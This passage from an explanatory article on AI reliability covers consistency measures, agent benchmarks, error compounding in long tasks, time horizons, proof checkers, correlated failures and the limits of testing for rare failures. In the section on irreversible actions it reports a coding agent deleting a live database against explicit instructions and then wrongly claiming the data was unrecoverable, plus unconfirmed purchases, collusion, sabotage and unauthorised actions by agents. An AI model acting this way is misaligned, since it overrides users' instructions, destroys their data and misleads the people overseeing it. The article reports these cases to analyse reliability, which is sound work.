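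The second version's alert threshold still has to be adjusted for each health system. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. False alarms also remained common, since only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these settings had sepsis.

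Its measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on the same 198,494 visits under three standard definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Another 2026 evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, gives 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

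In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Right once and right every time

A model can also fail when nothing about the task or the conditions has changed. Researchers describe this inconsistency with two measures. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all k. If each try has an independent probability p of success,

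pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When p is 90%, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. With 16 tries, pass@k is practically 100% but pass^k is 18.5%. Pass@k is a reasonable measure when there is a way to recognise a success and throw away the rest, such as a computer that checks proofs. Pass^k is more relevant to an airline chatbot, because customers act on whatever answer they get.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so average accuracy can't show how consistent a system is. Two agents can both have 60% accuracy even if one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task.

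| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99.0% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |

Agent A is much easier to manage, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else. Agent B has the better pass@5, but nobody can rely on it for any particular task.

Some of the variation between answers is deliberate. Models usually choose each word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable word, but its output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and a busy server may use a different order. This tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and that word then affects the rest of the answer.

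In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent each safety-related prompt to a model 100 times. The model gave unsafe or otherwise unacceptable answers 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% of the time at temperature 1. If a model fails on a prompt 5.5% of the time, a tester who tries that prompt three times has an 84% chance of seeing no failure.

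Users of ordinary chatbots see inconsistency too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases. Randomness may not explain all of these, because a chatbot's answer can also change when its maker updates it or its web search returns different pages.

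### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released the exam with the coffee mugs, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with images. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

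Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools and scored them on whole families as well as single answers. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can succeed at all, while family pass^4 measures whether it succeeds consistently across repeated tries and across the variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and all reached 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 scores averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the two family measures was 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the worst.

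Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers per family. If errors were independent and each answer had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right in 0.97^16, or 61%, of families. The figure would be 52% at 96% accuracy and 72% at 98%. The actual average of 85.8% is much higher, so errors must cluster in certain families. The clustering is only partial, because if a model failed every question in some families and none in the others, its family score would equal its single-try accuracy of 96% to 98%.

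A model with 97% accuracy would make about 65 errors if it answered all 544 questions four times. If those errors were independent, about 53 families of questions would contain at least one. A score of 85.8% means that only about 19 families do, with an average of three or four wrong answers out of 16 in each. So after a model gets one question wrong, it will probably answer most similar questions correctly, but its chance of error on them is well above the usual 3%.

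Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many of the questions include images, so it should not be read as an error rate. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that the model misreads the image at the start and further reasoning builds on the misreading.

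Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong, so these scores don't measure everyday error rates. They tried each original question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question with a 1% error rate would have an 18% chance of passing this filter, compared with 88% for a question with a 10% error rate. Reviewers also had to agree that a leading model's failure on the question would look absurd. The models would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions.

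The filter may also cause the exam to miss weaknesses that appeared only in later models, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions in May and June 2026. Favouritism seems less of a concern, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's own models came first.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

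Humanity's First Exam covers single questions, while Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that use tools. They used twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
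| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success, using calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran each task five times, calculated (2p − 1)² from the share p of successful runs, and averaged the results over all tasks. If an agent approves a valid refund in three runs and refuses it in two, it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. It would score 1 if it approved the refund every time or wrongly refused it every time. The score measures consistency separately from accuracy, so a high score is not enough to recommend an agent.

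The robustness metrics divide accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy. If rewording an agent's instructions lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60%, the agent scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

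The dimensions improved unevenly. Calibration and safety got noticeably better, but agents that could solve a task still often failed on some attempts. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Many were more sensitive to paraphrases, so an agent that can recover from a server error might still do worse when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models were generally only modestly better at handling paraphrases.

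Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the same models might have produced different results with other software around them. They used an AI judge to assess safety, and their choice of metrics was partly subjective. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

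Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a model look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct will appear overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They found that calibration was noticeably better on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

They also defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can differ as much as Agent A and Agent B.

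This is a good reason to measure reliability, but the objection has some merit for easy tasks. On Humanity's First Exam, nearly all the models could succeed given several tries, and the best succeeded much more consistently than the worst. Newer models have also overtaken the latest ones that Rabanser and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the flat trend in that study may not describe the models of late 2026. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on about one in 13 families of questions that most people can answer.

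### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Agent A and Agent B show two kinds of error that statisticians call bias and variance. Bias is the error in a system's average behaviour, and variance is the error that comes from its behaviour changing between tries. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this distinction to AI failures:

error = bias² + variance

For a task that a model either passes or fails, with probability p of passing, this becomes

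1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

On a task that Agent A always fails, its probability of success, p, is 0, so its error is 1, all from bias. Agent B's error on every task is 0.4, with 0.16 from bias and 0.24 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for Agent A and 60% for Agent B.

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 tries at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions led to longer reasoning, but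 when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still much more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as these models got larger, but bias fell faster.

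Error-incoherence can rise even as a model improves. On a single pass-or-fail task it equals p, the probability of passing, so a model that improves from 60% to 90% on every task has higher error-incoherence but makes a quarter as many errors. Comparisons of models of different sizes should therefore look at total error as well. This effect can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, since their accuracy was about the same.

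Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, where they believe training rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more consistently. They didn't investigate what causes the incoherence.

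Repeated attempts can reduce variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 tries, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and bias stayed the same. A majority vote would never help Agent A with the tasks it always fails. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would raise Agent B's accuracy from 60% to 68% with five independent tries and to about 98% with 101. However, an agent that issues refunds or deletes files usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

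## How errors spread through long tasks and linked systems

An AI agent can fail at any step of a long task, and one bad step can spoil the ones that follow. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success and the task needs all n of them, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.99^n

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting every step right is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, but people often use it to argue that agents are unfit for long tasks.

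A 1% failure rate per step doesn't determine how often a 100-step task succeeds, because that also depends on whether the failures occur in the same runs. If all 100 steps fail together in 1% of runs, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions, the task succeeds 99% of the time. If every run instead contains exactly one failure, the task never succeeds. Errors on Humanity's First Exam clustered in certain families of questions, and similar clustering in an agent's errors would raise its chance of success above the 37% expected if steps failed independently.

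Correcting errors also raises the success rate. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

### How success falls with task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how success falls as real tasks, mostly in software, get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. That length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes, which is often several times shorter.

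Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

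Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. An agent might have a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in every minute of human work that the task contains. Its 50% horizon, T50, would then be a half-life like that of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/T50)

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at any given level of reliability. This model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured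 ratio was 0.25, which is reasonably close given the noise in the data.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks. Their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and above 20% at 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (The paper prints 6.25%, but squaring the rate each time the task length doubles gives 0.4%.)

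In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A lower k improves the odds on tasks longer than the 50% horizon but worsens them on shorter ones, which matters to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two curves give these task lengths:

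| Success rate needed | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR uses a third curve, which fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

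The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Assuming a constant risk of failure per human minute is therefore a rough approximation at best.

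A more basic problem is that these curves average over tasks of differing difficulty, so they can show a falling hazard even when the risk within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per step on half of its tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. Its average success rate is 63% at 10 steps and 47% at 20, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 63% at 10 steps would give 39% at 20. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like these can't rule out a constant or even a rising hazard within tasks. Tasks of the same length do differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

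Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, and the estimates for several leading models suggested that the hazard rises during a task. That conclusion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, so Zhao tested the assumption directly.

The test used chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Every 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In further experiments, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens (words or pieces of words). The effect was larger in another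 small model, gpt-oss-20b, at 48 and 96 steps.

Errors also became more frequent in the second half of the task. If Qwen3-8B's error rate had stayed at its first-half level, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher. When Zhao restarted the model at step 25 from the correct value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. These models are far from the best available and used no tools, so the numbers don't transfer to current agents. The results do show that multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can overestimate success on long ones as well as underestimate it.

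### What an outside checker changes

Zhao's restart worked because someone knew the correct value at step 24. An outside checker can help in a similar way at every step by rejecting bad work before later steps depend on it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a checker rejects 99% of the bad steps, and the agent tries again after each rejection. About one accepted step in 10,000 will be wrong, and a 100-step task will succeed about 99% of the time, compared with 37% without the checker.

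The clearest example is the Fermat's Last Theorem proof that Anthropic published in September 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it, and the new work translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher.

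The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 5% of the time. The proof is dependable anyway, because Lean rejected every step that didn't follow and the agents had to try again. Long proofs are much harder for human reviewers to check. When Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed a year to repair it.

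Even with Lean, the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded only after they moved to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher directing them. They started with a list of milestones and 47 results from the earlier proof, and a program still checked everything they submitted.

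A proof checker doesn't verify that the statement it checks is the one people care about. Anthropic used a separate program to compare its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the version in Lean's main library. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself.

Checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let the security firm produce a very short bogus proof with a mark of approval next to it. Lean evaluated the same piece of text in two ways and got different answers, which created a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A standard check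 also exposes the bogus proof, because it relies on an assumption beyond Lean's three standard ones. Anthropic's proof uses only those three.

Other kinds of work have weaker checkers or none.

| Work | Available check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | A statement that means something other than its readers think |
| Timetables and puzzles | A program that tests the answer against the stated conditions | A condition that nobody stated |
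| Software | Compilers and automated tests | A fault that no test covers |
| Medical advice, legal strategy, choice of research topic | Expert judgment and later events | A mistake that experts share or notice too late |

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can score, and it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Its November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Automatic checks also make it easier to train models, so models tend to do best at the work that is easiest to verify. The Fermat proof is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the same agents would choose a medical treatment.

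### Actions that take effect at once

A checker can prevent harm only if it acts before the step takes effect. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the project was under a freeze and he had repeatedly instructed the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

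The agent had been told not to delete the database but had permission to delete it. If an agent obeys such an instruction 99.9% of the time, independently on each action, it has a 63% chance of disobeying at least once over 1,000 actions. Taking away its permission to delete live data removes this risk even if it disobeys the instruction, as long as it can't get around the restriction.

The same command can cause serious or minor harm depending on the circumstances. Lemkin's data could be recovered only because a usable earlier copy existed. Rabanser and colleagues mention a milder case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A shop may refund an unwanted purchase, but no one can undo the disclosure of a confidential file after a stranger has read it.

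Backups protect only what their owner controls. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests that Pan and colleagues discuss, agents affected real systems outside the test environment. An agent's mistake can therefore affect the computers of people who never agreed to the test and may have no backup. The testers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards, so these cases don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

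### Why a second checker disappoints

An obvious response to an imperfect checker is to add another. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01%. In practice, checkers tend to miss the same errors. If p is each one's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, per million |
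|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

One checker alone would miss 10,000 errors. If the two checkers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only about half of these, and 50 times as many errors get through as would if the failures were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 lets through 11 times as many. Correlated failures can help a long chain of steps, as in the example where all 100 steps fail together, but they weaken a backup because it is more likely to fail when people need it.

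In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson used ordinary software to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. Each version got more than 99% of a million test cases right, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made similar mistakes on the harder ones.

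Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers often use overlapping training text and similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. Errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or underlying design, and between the more accurate models even when their developers and designs differed.

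Good models may agree on wrong answers because some are more tempting than others, without sharing any particular defect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But the reason for the agreement matters little to someone relying on a second model as a reviewer, because the error gets through either way.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their individual failure rates. A checker is more useful if it uses different information or a different method. If a model calculates a refund, a program that compares the amount with the original payment will probably catch more mistakes than another copy of the model would. A human reviewer can also help, unless the model's answer has already influenced them.

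### Normal accidents and high reliability

Adding checkers can also create new ways to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling because another misleading reading suggested the system had too much water.

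Perrow identified two properties that make such accidents likely. Interactive complexity means parts of a system can affect each other in ways its operators neither expect nor immediately understand. Tight coupling means one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning they follow from the design even if they are rare.

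Complexity and tight coupling call for conflicting kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate surprises, but a tightly coupled system requires immediate, centrally planned responses. Extra safety devices may not resolve the conflict, because each one adds parts that can interact.

A chatbot is loosely coupled to the world if a person reads its answers before acting. A group of agents that pass work to each other and can issue payments is much closer to Perrow's dangerous combination of complexity and tight coupling. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to system-wide failures, and reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to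 more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. In those cases, a company that tracked only completed tasks would have considered the longer chain an improvement.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, became more hopeful by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. On the aircraft carriers they observed, crews trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw a hazard. Authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. In their view, an organisation can manage complexity and tight coupling if it puts safety first and keeps learning from small mistakes.

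Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. The absence of accidental war seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found many close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. In 1968, for example, an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was monitoring the base as a backup in case the radar went silent. If the crash had set off a nuclear explosion, it could have looked like the Soviet attack that the bomber was meant to detect.

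Neither theory is easy to test. Complexity and coupling have no agreed scale, and investigators can usually find both after an accident. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so their studies can't show how many others followed similar practices and failed. Carrier crews also learn from thousands of landings with equipment that changes slowly. A company that replaces the model behind its agents every few months has much less time to discover how they fail together.

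## Why rare catastrophic errors escape testing

An AI system can pass all of 1,000 tests and still fail thousands of times a day once it is widely used. Passing them all rules out a high failure rate, but ruling out a very low one takes far more tests than most developers can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any failure rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the one for which

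(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, and at that rate a million uses a day would produce 3,000 failures a day.

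The actual rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't tell the possibilities apart.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs in one in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Showing by testing alone that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million tests without that failure.

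If the system fails once in n tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. Developers normally respond to a failure by changing the system, so the earlier clean tests were run on a different version. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

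The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Checking can also be slow. The students who checked research answers for HalluHard needed about ten hours for ten responses. At that rate, checking 3 million responses would take roughly 1,500 years of full-time work.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation targets can be as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets such a target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. Reaching that total would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines running at once about 340 years.

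Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* made this argument for conventional programs. The two NASA researchers considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means its average time to failure is ten billion hours. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure.

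| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. A good estimate also requires more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

Engineers can try to reduce testing by fixing each bug as it appears, measuring how quickly the failure rate falls, and projecting the trend forward. They call this reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate, about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs, after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would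 take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from testing a command and control program. By the program's 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The paper also cites a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

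Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs but can process them quickly. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to meet their target. A program that receives one input a day can meet the same target in 1.3 years if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. An AI system that makes one decision a day could still be hard to test because, as Butler and Finelli point out, judging whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

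### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, to work out how much this knowledge helps. For an observer who starts with no information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of surviving another t hours:

chance of survival = t₀/(t₀ + t)

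A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires first observing a billion failure-free hours.

An observer who starts with more confidence also ends with more, but the test may add very little to it. Suppose an engineer believes before testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raise the million hours to 1,001,000. Almost all the confidence comes from the original belief, so the engineer needs good reasons for holding it.

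A good track record is one possible reason to expect a new system to be reliable. If a development method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all n attempts, and there was no earlier reason to trust or distrust the method, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next system will fall short. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of two programs. The assumption is at least as doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

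Mathematical proof can give much greater confidence, but it covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings. Redundant versions of a program help less than one would hope, because their failures are correlated. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger reliability claims, but none close to one failure per billion hours.

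Littlewood and Strigini revisited the question 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found their basic message still valid, although faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests. With enough simulated testing, the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

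Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject such probabilities altogether, because nobody can measure them well and people can fool themselves with a made-up number. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty about a system remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They consider it a benefit of the method if an honest calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system enters service.

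They also suggest asking how likely it is that a program has no faults at all. If that chance is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that no bug will ever make the program fail, however long it runs. The argument is promising for a short program that engineers can analyse completely, but it doesn't work for a large language model, which already makes measurable errors and has no complete specification to satisfy.

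### What 271 million miles can settle

Driving is a good test of these ideas because miles are easy to count and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

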